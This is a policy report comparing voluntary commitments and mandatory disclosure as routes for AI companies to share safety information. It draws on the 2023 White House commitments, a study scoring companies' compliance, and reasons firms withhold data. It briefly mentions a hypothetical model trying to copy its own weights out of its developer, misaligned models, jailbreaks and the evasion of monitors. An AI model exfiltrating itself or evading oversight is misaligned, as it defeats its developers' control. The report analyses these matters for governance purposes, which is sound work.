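# Voluntary commitments and mandatory disclosure: how far AI companies can be relied on to share safety information

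## Kinds of safety information and who receives it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Laws often define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build these models, and each knows far more about its own than any government, competitor or customer. Safety information is what a company knows about the dangers of its models: what harm a model could help someone do, how it performed in tests, what safeguards it has, how well the company protects its files and what has gone wrong.

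Outsiders get this information mainly through voluntary promises from companies, such as those several made at the White House in 2023, or through laws that require disclosure, which California, New York and the European Union have since passed. The choice matters most for models that a company has built but not yet released. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model with gold-medal ability in competition mathematics, which the company planned to keep internal for months after launching GPT-5. It also argues that internal models are the first to gain abilities useful for both attack and defence, such as breaking into computer systems.

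### What a developer learns, and when

A developer learns about a model gradually, over months. Anthropic described this process in detail in the April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A system card, or model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests.

Anthropic tests several saved versions of a model during training, and early indications suggested that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities. The company was worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before staff could use it widely. On 24 February it began internal deployment of an early version, meaning that it used the model for its own work. Tests showed that the model could, on its own, find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in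 major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic also let outside groups, including some government organisations, test the model before its release, which is known as pre-release access. It then released the model only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence.

Some of what Anthropic knew about Mythos Preview was less definite than a test score, and a rule that required companies to share only scores would miss much of it. The model did so well on many of the most objective tests that the results were not very informative, so the company relied on trends and on reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective". It also found oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model.

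Developers can also revise their risk assessments as they learn more. Later in 2026, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) from very low to low. Recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

How long outsiders wait for such knowledge varies. According to *How useful is the information you get*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the long first phase, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) about seven months before releasing it, and kept its o1 model secret for ten months. Redwood thinks the gap has mostly closed because competition now pushes companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. That may be true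 of ordinary releases, but it fits Mythos Preview less well. Anthropic kept that model off general sale because of its capabilities, although it did publish the system card.

Most writers have confined the term "internal deployment" to models that only the developer can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. Under their definition, a model already on sale also counts as internally deployed if it writes the code for training its successor.

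### Five kinds of information, four recipients

Capabilities and test results are easy to confuse. For example, the statement that a model can find flaws in web browsers describes a capability. The test results behind it are how many flaws the model found, in which software, with how much help, and with its safeguards on or off. Safeguards make a real difference to the results, and Anthropic runs some of its tests on a "helpful only" version of a model that has none.

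Information about safeguards is more sensitive, because a full description can help an attacker get round them. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training that shapes a model's behaviour from the monitors and filters that catch forbidden actions. A company can usually describe the training without exposing a weakness, but details of the monitors and filters can expose one. Security information concerns the protection of the model's files, especially its weights, which are the numbers set during training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring.

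An incident report is a notice to an authority that a model has caused serious harm or come close to doing so. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) count deaths, serious injuries and damage to critical infrastructure as incidents. They also count near misses, which the incident databases of the time left out. A model's failed attempt to copy its own files out of the company would be one example of a near miss. The five kinds of safety information partly overlap. Kolt and colleagues concede that an advanced technique for controlling a model reveals something about its capabilities as well as its safeguards.

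Of the possible recipients, the public has the weakest claim to detail, because rivals and attackers can read whatever the public can. Charnock and colleagues would give the public high-level summaries and send the sensitive remainder to regulators and trusted evaluators. Governments can do more with the information, such as order further tests, protect their own systems or change the law. But Kolt and colleagues set conditions for a government recipient, including secure handling of secrets and enough technical skill to understand the reports, and they say governments still have to build this combination.

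Safety information can also be useful to rival companies, because a competitor may have the same fault in its own model and be best placed to fix it. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose that developers exchange information on risks and safeguards, but only with those who also contribute, and that details of training go only to governments. But some information could do harm if rivals had it. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its competitors may speed up in response.

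Outside evaluators can check a company's claims against the model itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that assesses AI risks, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also shared the models' unedited reasoning and private information on how staff used and monitored the models. Such access depends on the companies' goodwill, and evaluators "have to stay on their good side", as one interviewee put it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). METR acknowledges that this influenced its decision to leave out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

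The table outlines what each recipient could use. It builds on proposals by Kolt and Charnock and their colleagues. Companies share much less than this today.

| Kind of information | The public | Governments | Rival companies | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Plain statement of dangerous abilities | Full account, including models still in training | Warning that a dangerous ability has appeared | Access to the model |
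| Test results | Summary in the system card | Complete results | Results and test methods | Enough detail to repeat the tests |
| Safeguards | General description | Details and known weaknesses | Methods that work | The safeguards themselves, to attack |
| Security of the model's files | Standard the company says it meets | Details, and prompt notice of theft | Warning of methods of attack | Confidential inspection |
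| Incidents | Account once publication is safe | Prompt report, near misses included | Cause and remedy | Records of what happened |

No company will give every kind of safety information to every audience, and some kinds are easier to share than others. For internally deployed models, Charnock and colleagues identify four kinds that they think would be informative to outsiders and place little burden on the company: which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how the models' capabilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards are in place, and what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews. They propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changes significantly.

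### Promises, duties and licences

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to act in a certain way, with no legal penalty attached to the promise itself. Many companies have made one by publishing a safety framework, a set of rules that state which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to give specified information to the public or to an authority, with a penalty for failing to. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) uses "disclosure" for information given to the public and "registration" for information given to the government. In this report, both count as mandatory disclosure if the law requires them.

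Licensing goes further, because it forbids an activity until an official permits it. A company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States has to submit its studies to the Food and Drug Administration and wait for its decision. If the company only had a duty to disclose, it could submit alarming results and start selling the next day. Guha and colleagues point out that the names of these rules can be misleading. Pesticide "registration" in American law, for example, amounts to licensing, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits before approving it.

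*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares policy proposals from five AI companies and finds that they differ on whether government should be able to block a release. Anthropic wants a 15-day deadline for reporting stolen weights and an agency that can block dangerous releases. Microsoft proposed licences in 2023. Google would have developers certify their own models to a supervised industry body, so that no official has a general power to refuse. OpenAI wants a stronger government testing centre but does not address whether it should be able to halt a release. Meta rejects review before release and offers disclosure without a licence, giving the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

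*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considered licences for both development and wide release, and noted that companies' internal use of models before release blurs the boundary between the two. A licence for release alone would not cover that internal use.

The first of three borderline cases for these definitions is a promise made under threat of legislation. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and independent audits, which Duball described as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The government was considering whether to make the terms binding at the time, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White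 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The dates make a breach easier to spot, but the accord is still voluntary because the law that would make it binding does not yet exist.

A contractual promise to share safety information falls between a voluntary commitment and mandatory disclosure. Suppose a government department agrees to buy a model on condition that it sees the safety tests first. If the company withholds them, the department can go to court, but the company chose to sign, and nobody else can enforce the terms. The value of such a contract also depends on how it is drafted. METR's agreements gave the four companies no right to approve its public report, but they let a company redact its private information, or withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved what METR could use.

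The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary only in the sense that a company may decline to sign it. A company that declines must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, the law underlying the code. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) uses its title phrase to explain the approach of California's law, under which companies design their own safety practices but must disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check the claims.

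### The central question and a test case

Any of these arrangements can be judged by which information goes to whom, when, and what happens to a company that stays silent. A joint statement of 5 December 2026 shows why all the parts are needed. In it, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government "promptly" and consulted it on what to tell the public and when. The public learned that the weaknesses exist, but not the methods or the exact dates of discovery, so it cannot tell how long it waited to be told. The companies mention no penalty that either would have faced for saying nothing.

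Applying each disclosure arrangement to the same hypothetical case makes them easier to compare. In January, a company finds that its newly trained model can discover serious flaws in widely used software. Its engineers use the model in their own work for five months before the company puts it on sale in June. During that time, nobody steals the model's files and no accidents happen.

Several outsiders would want to know in January. The makers of the flawed software could start repairs, and government agencies could protect their own networks. Rival companies could check whether their models have the same ability, and an outside evaluator could test whether the company's safeguards hold. If they hear only in June, they lose five months in which someone with a similar model might find the same flaws. A duty to report incidents would never apply to this case, because no incident has occurred.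 A system card published on the day of release would come five months after the discovery.

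## What the 2023 White House commitments secured

Leading AI companies made their first major promises to a government on 21 July 2023, when President Biden's administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI never joined, and Seamans, of New York University, noted its absence at the time.

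All sixteen signed essentially the same eight commitments. In brief, they promised to:

1. test their models by red-teaming, which means trying to make a model do harm in order to find its weaknesses, with help from outside experts;
2. work toward sharing information on risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves and disloyal staff;
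4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws in their AI systems;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example by watermarking;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

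The second and sixth commitments matter most for disclosure. They differ a good deal in how much they ask of a company.

### The wording on sharing and reporting

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full July text. The second commitment is headed "Work toward information sharing among companies and governments". The only definite act it commits companies to is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" through which they can develop shared standards and good practice. The forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about new capabilities and threats. Companies will also "engage closely" with governments, civil society and academics, "as appropriate".

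A company could therefore keep the second commitment by joining a suitable group and attending its meetings. It did not promise to tell anyone about any particular discovery, or to do so by a deadline. The White House described the promise in broader terms in its September announcement, writing that the companies "commit to sharing information across the industry and with governments". The announcement gave good safety practice, attempts to get round safeguards and technical collaboration as examples, but left out dangerous capabilities, which are in the commitment's heading.

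The sixth commitment is worded more firmly and is clear about who receives the information. Companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Much like a system card, each report should include the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of the adversarial tests the company used to judge whether the model was fit to release.

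The duty to report begins only when a company releases a model to the public, and the company decides which releases are "significant". Companies may also hold back results on dangerous capabilities that it would not be "responsible to publicly disclose". That exception is reasonable, but nothing in the text requires companies to share those results in another way, such as by sending them to a government agency in confidence. Only the third commitment mentions unreleased models by name, and in it companies promise to keep them secure.

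When the text came out, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien pointed out other gaps in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Companies promised to red-team their models but not to act on the results in any particular way. They did not have to brief their senior managers on the tests before those managers decided whether to release a model, or let outside experts test the final version rather than an earlier one that further training might change.

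The commitments have no end date, but companies "intend" them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This clause made the promises a stopgap and, at least on paper, independent of any one president. It leaves open whose regulations count. A signer could argue that the disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union have ended its promise to report publicly. A critic could reply that the companies made the promise to the federal government and that only a federal rule can replace it.

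The September signers agreed to a slightly weaker version in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Their forum would share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The mention of laws changes little, since companies must obey them anyway, but the mention of contracts may matter more because a company chooses which contracts to sign. If it has signed a confidentiality agreement with a customer or business partner, it can withhold whatever the agreement covers and still keep the commitment.

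### Which models the promises covered

In both versions, the commitments that mention particular models apply only to new and powerful ones. The July version limited them to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. None of these was covered, so the companies made no promises under the sixth commitment about the models people were using at the time.

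Under the July wording, most of the September signers, such as Salesforce and Cohere, could have kept releasing new models without reporting on any of them, as long as none overtook OpenAI's. The September version therefore compares a new model with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". It does not apply this test to the seven companies that had signed in July.

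The table shows how the two wordings treat different models, if "current" means current at the time of release.

| Model | July wording | September wording |
|---|---|---|
| Already on sale when the company signed | Left out | Left out |
| New, and stronger than every other model in existence | Covered | Covered |
| New, and its maker's best, but weaker than a rival's released model | Left out | Covered |
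| New, and stronger than every released model, but weaker than one its maker keeps for internal use | Covered | Left out |
| Cheaper or smaller version of its maker's best model | Left out | Left out |
| Unusually good at one dangerous task, but not stronger overall | Left out | Left out |

The fourth row follows from a small difference in wording. The July text gives *released* models as its example of the frontier, while the September text refers to the best model that a company has *produced*. Read literally, the September version lets a company with a powerful internal model release a weaker one without a report, even if the released model is the best on the market. The drafters probably did not intend this.

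The last row is more worrying, because safety information is often about a single ability. A model that is modest overall but very good at designing toxins would fall outside both versions. Neither version gives a way to measure whether a model is "overall more powerful".

The scope of the commitments also depends on what "current" means. If it refers to July 2023, they cover every model more powerful than GPT-4 was then, which by now includes a great many. If its meaning shifts as new models are released, they cover only a model that takes the lead, and a company in second place is exempt until it catches up.

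These limits probably don't apply to the second commitment, because it doesn't mention a particular model. In principle it covers anything a company has built, but it requires only membership of a forum.

### How the companies scored

The White House did not set up a system for checking whether companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the most thorough attempt to find out. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each excerpted from the text, and scored all 16 companies on them. A company got a point if its own published material showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, and they stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

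Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call the initial agreement substantial, but two people assigning points at random, at the study's average rate, would have agreed about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, such as the promise to "protect children". Given how often the two scorers disagreed, differences of a point or two between companies mean little.

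Most of the differences were much larger than that. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%, though abstracts of the paper give 52%, 53% or 54%. The July signers averaged 69% and the September signers 44.6%. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety.

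The companies scored 34 of a possible 64 points on information sharing, almost exactly the overall average, but their scores dropped steeply from one indicator to the next.

| What the company had to show | Companies that did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 | 100% |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 | 56.3% |
| Its forum shares information on risks | 7 | 43.8% |
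| It shares non-public information with government | 2 | 12.5% |

All 16 companies earned the first point by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, set up by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The commitment is to "establish or join" a forum, so joining one is enough for full marks. Wang and colleagues did not count membership towards the other indicators, because they could not tell whether members told each other about risks, and they found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through the consortium. Without the point for membership, the companies' total falls to 18 out of 48, or 37.5%.

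Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with government. Each had signed a memorandum of understanding that let the US AI Safety Institute examine its models directly. A memorandum is evidence that a company agreed to give access, but not of what officials learned from it. The researchers gave no credit for selling AI systems to the government, executives' testimony to Congress or answers to official investigations. Companies do share information in these ways, but they would do so without the commitments.

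The companies did better at public reporting, at least where the information also served as advertising. All 16 described what their models could do, which the researchers note the market rewards. All but Apple listed unsuitable uses for their models. Despite its high score, OpenAI missed the points for reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming had covered every risk area listed in the commitments, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves.

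The companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them scored zero. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme to detect insider threats, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and controls on access. The paper's results section also gives an average of 22.9%, but with eleven companies on zero and none of the other five above two-thirds, the average could not exceed 21%. The highest average, 92.2%, was for watermarking, but it is inflated because the researchers gave the points to the half of the companies that made no models that produce sound or images. The eight that did make such models averaged about 84%.

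### What the scores can and cannot prove

A company could keep its promise and still score zero in this study, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish much. A company might run an excellent programme against insider threats and have good reason not to publicise it. It might also brief officials regularly under an agreement that forbids either side to mention the briefings, so the 12.5% for sharing with government is best read as a minimum.

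This defence does not work for public reporting. If a company promises to publish a model's limitations and a careful search finds no such publication, the company has not kept its promise. Its only real defence is that the promise did not cover the model. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship at the end of 2024 whether or not it was "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that signed in July 2023 and had a weaker model could argue that it had never promised a report.

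The researchers' method also raised scores by giving credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter about companies' own claims to have met a commitment. Meta had argued that it met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers refused to count the same publications twice. Salesforce had cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but it did not get that point because it did not state that the programme covered its AI systems.

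It is harder still to know whether the promises changed anything. The study has no measurement from before July 2023 and no comparison with companies that did not sign. The researchers' automated searches covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", so they could include work finished months before the company signed. Seamans thought in July 2023 that some of the promised practices were "likely already being done". The researchers suspect that the July signers did better because their existing business practices fit the commitments more closely. The highest-scoring companies may simply have cared most about safety or had the most staff to write about it.

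The clearest sign that the commitments had an effect would be a company taking a specific, burdensome step that it had not taken before and that competitors outside the agreement did not take. The scores show no such case. The memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed come closest, but 14 other companies had made the same promise and could show nothing similar.

### The first anniversary and the case for the defence

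In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signers what they had done about each commitment, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the survey found evidence of investment in safety research and of progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, public reporting and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI policy, assessed the year in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*. She saw some good practices in how the companies treated their own products, but thought they were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights.

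Wang and colleagues could count only what companies had published, which is the main weakness of the later study. Heikkilä's survey is useful because it let the companies describe work that was not public, and the evidence on information sharing was still thin. The companies may have had more to tell than they could fit in a short reply to a reporter, but the two methods support the same conclusion.

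*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published by the website Transformer for the anniversary, was harsher. In it, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. These programmes arguably still complied because the commitment was so loosely worded. Stein-Perlman also criticised OpenAI for leaving problems with its models out of its programme, whereas Wang and colleagues later gave the company both points for rewarding outside reports. OpenAI may have changed the programme in the meantime, or the two assessments may have used different standards.

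Transformer also quoted Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, who said of companies that claimed to have red-teamed thoroughly that "we don't actually know the results of their red teaming". The sixth commitment was supposed to give the public those results.

Defenders of the commitments argue that promises were quick to obtain and easy to adapt, and that lawmakers could learn from them. They do not usually claim that the promises were enough. The commitments did come quickly. Biden met the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and seven companies had signed by late July. In that time, the administration also consulted 20 other countries. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected binding rules to take much longer. Its *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) credited the promises with "some measure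 of accountability" in the meantime.

The change of scope between July and September is a fair example of flexibility. The administration found that its first wording did not suit a new group of companies and replaced it within two months. A legislature could not easily have done that. Wang and colleagues add that companies under a voluntary scheme can try different methods and pursue goals other than limiting their legal risk. Ee and O'Brien also suggested that a public request from the White House could reassure any companies worried that antitrust law forbids them to cooperate on safety.

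The commitments served as a model for later policy. Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required some developers to report to the government, "built on the voluntary commitments", according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). In 2024, a further set of commitments on sexual images made without consent gave companies different tasks according to what they do. Wang and colleagues had criticised the 2023 text for treating all its signers alike, and welcomed the change.

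Supporters and critics of the 2023 commitments both wanted binding regulation. The Center for AI Safety, a research group, strongly backed the commitments and hoped that binding rules would follow. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre called them "a valuable first step" that had to lead to regulation. EPIC thought them inadequate and also wanted regulation. The main disagreement was over whether voluntary promises make a law more or less likely. Ee and O'Brien wondered whether the commitments would be a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it, since a government that can point to a signed promise may feel less pressure to legislate. The executive order is evidence that they were a building block, but it did not last.

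### After the change of administration

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025. This did not cancel the commitments, which were the companies' own promises and by their own terms should have continued. In 2023 the White House had undertaken to "remind these companies of their responsibilities", which was the closest the arrangement came to enforcement, but the officials who might have done this had now left.

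Within weeks Anthropic removed the commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the change. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that the deleted material included the pledge to share information on AI risks with industry and government. Anthropic left up its Biden-era promises on sexual images. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour the 2023 commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

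Clark may well have meant it, and Anthropic had one of the best records of any signer. But the deletion made the promise harder to check. Wang and colleagues had singled out the company's page on its voluntary commitments as an example for others, because it matched each promise with what the company had done to keep it. In a later version of that page, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the entry on AI management standards lists four related agreements, including one with the G7 countries and one from a summit in Seoul, but not the White House commitments.

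Trump's administration later sought voluntary commitments too, in a September 2026 accord with tech companies. The accord also raises the possibility of turning the companies' promises into law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### The company with the flaw-finding model

If the company in the test case had signed the 2023 commitments, whether they covered its model would depend on the model's general strength, not its ability to find flaws in software. Either wording would cover the model if it were the strongest in the world, but being very good at finding flaws would not be enough on its own.

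If the model is covered, the company has to protect its weights from January and should limit access to staff who need it. The company also has to red-team the model, including for this kind of ability, but only in preparation for a public release. The outside experts who help might see the model in February or in May. The promise to reward people who report flaws does not apply, because it concerns flaws in the company's AI, not flaws the AI finds in other people's software.

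The company joined a forum long ago, so it has already taken the only definite step in the second commitment. It may warn the forum's other members, the government or the makers of the flawed software. A conscientious company would probably do so, and could cite the commitments as a respectable reason. But if the company decides that a warning would alert its competitors, it can stay silent for five months without breaking the commitments.

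In June the company puts the model on sale and has to publish a report. The report should cover the tests of the model's hacking ability, except for anything that would be irresponsible to disclose, which clearly includes the details of unrepaired flaws. The makers of the software would learn from the report that a model now available to the public is good at finding flaws, but not which flaws it had found in their software.

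## Why developers withhold information about unreleased models

The company with the flaw-finding model could keep every promise it made in 2023 and still tell nobody about the model for five months. The usual explanation for such silence is economic:

1. Information about an unreleased model has commercial value.
2. What a company tells a government or an outside evaluator may reach its rivals.
3. Everyone shares the benefit of a disclosure, but the company that makes it bears the cost.
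4. A company facing competition will therefore tell less than the public needs.

The first three statements are premises and the fourth is the conclusion. Each premise is true of only some safety information.

### How far the argument holds

Companies behave as though information about their models is valuable. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety.

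But a lot of safety information is worth little to a rival. A rival could benefit from copying a training method that halves the cost of a model, but would gain little from knowing how many employees can access the weights. Wang and colleagues think companies could probably publish somewhat more than they do without harming their finances, reputation or security. Information also loses commercial value over time. Once a model is on sale, rivals can test it themselves, so earlier test results may be worth little to them.

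The evidence for leaks is mixed. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced it, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. The Next Web reported that the group exists to gather intelligence on unreleased models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems. The case shows that each additional recipient is another possible source of leaks. However, the recipient here was a contractor, not a government or an evaluator, and the people who gained access were not a rival company.

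Information also leaks from companies themselves. A news site published what it said was an internal memo by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, within a week of the memo's date, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The second premise therefore depends on how much a confidential report adds to the existing risk of leaks. Officials could also help a rival without leaking a document. If an agency buys from several AI companies and learns that one has a new ability, it may start asking the others for the same ability.

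To illustrate the third premise, suppose a warning in January about the flaw-finding model would save software users $100 million. It would cost the company $10 million by alerting its competitors, and save it $2 million because it uses some of the same software. Society as a whole would gain, but the company would lose $8 million, so it would not give the warning if it considered only its own finances.

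A company has more reason to share information about an unreleased model if it gets something in return. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several government agencies on Mythos before releasing it outside the company. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA then began using the model. Other developers can't count on such a reward. A June 2026 executive order relies on companies to volunteer their models for government testing before release, and Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* notes that questions remain about what they would gain and give up.

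The conclusion therefore holds as a tendency. It applies best to information that rivals could use and that a company gains nothing by sharing. Companies withhold other information for other reasons, some of which have nothing to do with rivals.

### Reasons for secrecy, and from whom

A company can protect its secrets through confidential filing, in which it reports to an agency that is not allowed to publish what it receives. This addresses concerns about rivals or the public, but not concerns about the agency itself. The table sorts the main reasons for withholding information by whether confidential filing addresses them.

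| Reason for withholding | From whom | Does confidential filing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets and training methods | Rivals | Yes |
| Showing rivals what is possible | Rivals | Yes |
| Release timing | Rivals and customers | Yes, unless the agency can delay the release |
| Securities rules | Investors | Mostly |
| Theft or leaks from the recipient | Everyone | No, because the filing is one more copy to steal |
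| Legal liability | Anyone who might sue | Only if the law keeps the filing out of court |
| Fear of regulation | Government | No |
| Distrust of government | Government | No |

Developers also want to protect trade secrets, which can weaken their promises to share safety information. Google DeepMind's safety framework says the company "aims" to tell the authorities if a model poses a serious, unaddressed risk to public safety, but makes this subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this wording half marks because it is vague. The exception is also broader than necessary, because US freedom-of-information law already exempts confidential commercial information from public release, and an agency assessing a danger usually needs the test results more than the training method.

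Developers withhold information partly because a rival that knows something can work will put more money into trying it, even without details. When OpenAI previewed its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method. DeepSeek may have started before OpenAI's announcement, so the four-month gap doesn't show how much the announcement helped. This reason for secrecy conflicts with safety, because a company that warns the public about its flaw-finding model also tells competitors that such a model is worth building.

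**Release timing.** If customers hear that a better model is coming, some will wait for it instead of buying the current one, and rivals can plan their own launches around it. Companies also worry that officials will slow them down. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Meta argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. Yet Meta would give the government partly trained models, so it objects to delay rather than to officials knowing about a model early.

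Securities rules can give publicly traded developers a reason to withhold information about unreleased models. News about a model can move the share price of companies such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day in February 2023, after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot getting a fact wrong. Under Regulation FD, the American fair-disclosure rule, a listed company that gives important information to analysts or investors must also give it to the public. The rule does not stop a company from reporting to a safety agency, and it exempts disclosures to recipients who agree to keep the information confidential.

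Securities law can make partial disclosure riskier than silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that, under the main rule against misleading statements, investors cannot sue a company for pure silence but can sue if an omission makes something it said misleading. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a listed company to say nothing about an unfinished model until it can disclose everything important.

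One reason developers withhold information is the risk that it will leak from the recipient. The more a report tells officials about a company's security, the more it would help a thief, and an agency that collects such reports from every developer becomes an attractive target. One remedy is for officials to inspect the records at the company's offices without taking copies.

Legal liability gives developers a reason to withhold test results, because a test that finds a danger is evidence that the company knew about it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages in 1978 after hearing that Ford's own crash tests had shown the Pinto's fuel tank to be unsafe. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million. An AI company could conclude that it should not write down bad results, or not run the test at all, which would be worse for safety than keeping the results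 secret. But hiding a known danger is also risky, because opponents in a lawsuit can demand internal documents, and a jury may punish concealment more harshly than it would a company that had warned people.

Developers may withhold information because they fear regulation, though a company is unlikely to admit this. The nearest documented case is a February 2026 meeting at which Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, praised the "exquisite capabilities" of Anthropic's model Claude and warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it without restrictions. Anthropic had not made a safety disclosure at the meeting, but the threat shows why a developer might hesitate to tell officials how powerful its next model is.

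### Distrust of government: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Hegseth's threat was part of a dispute that gives AI companies their best-documented reason to distrust the American government. The dispute began over how the military could use Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

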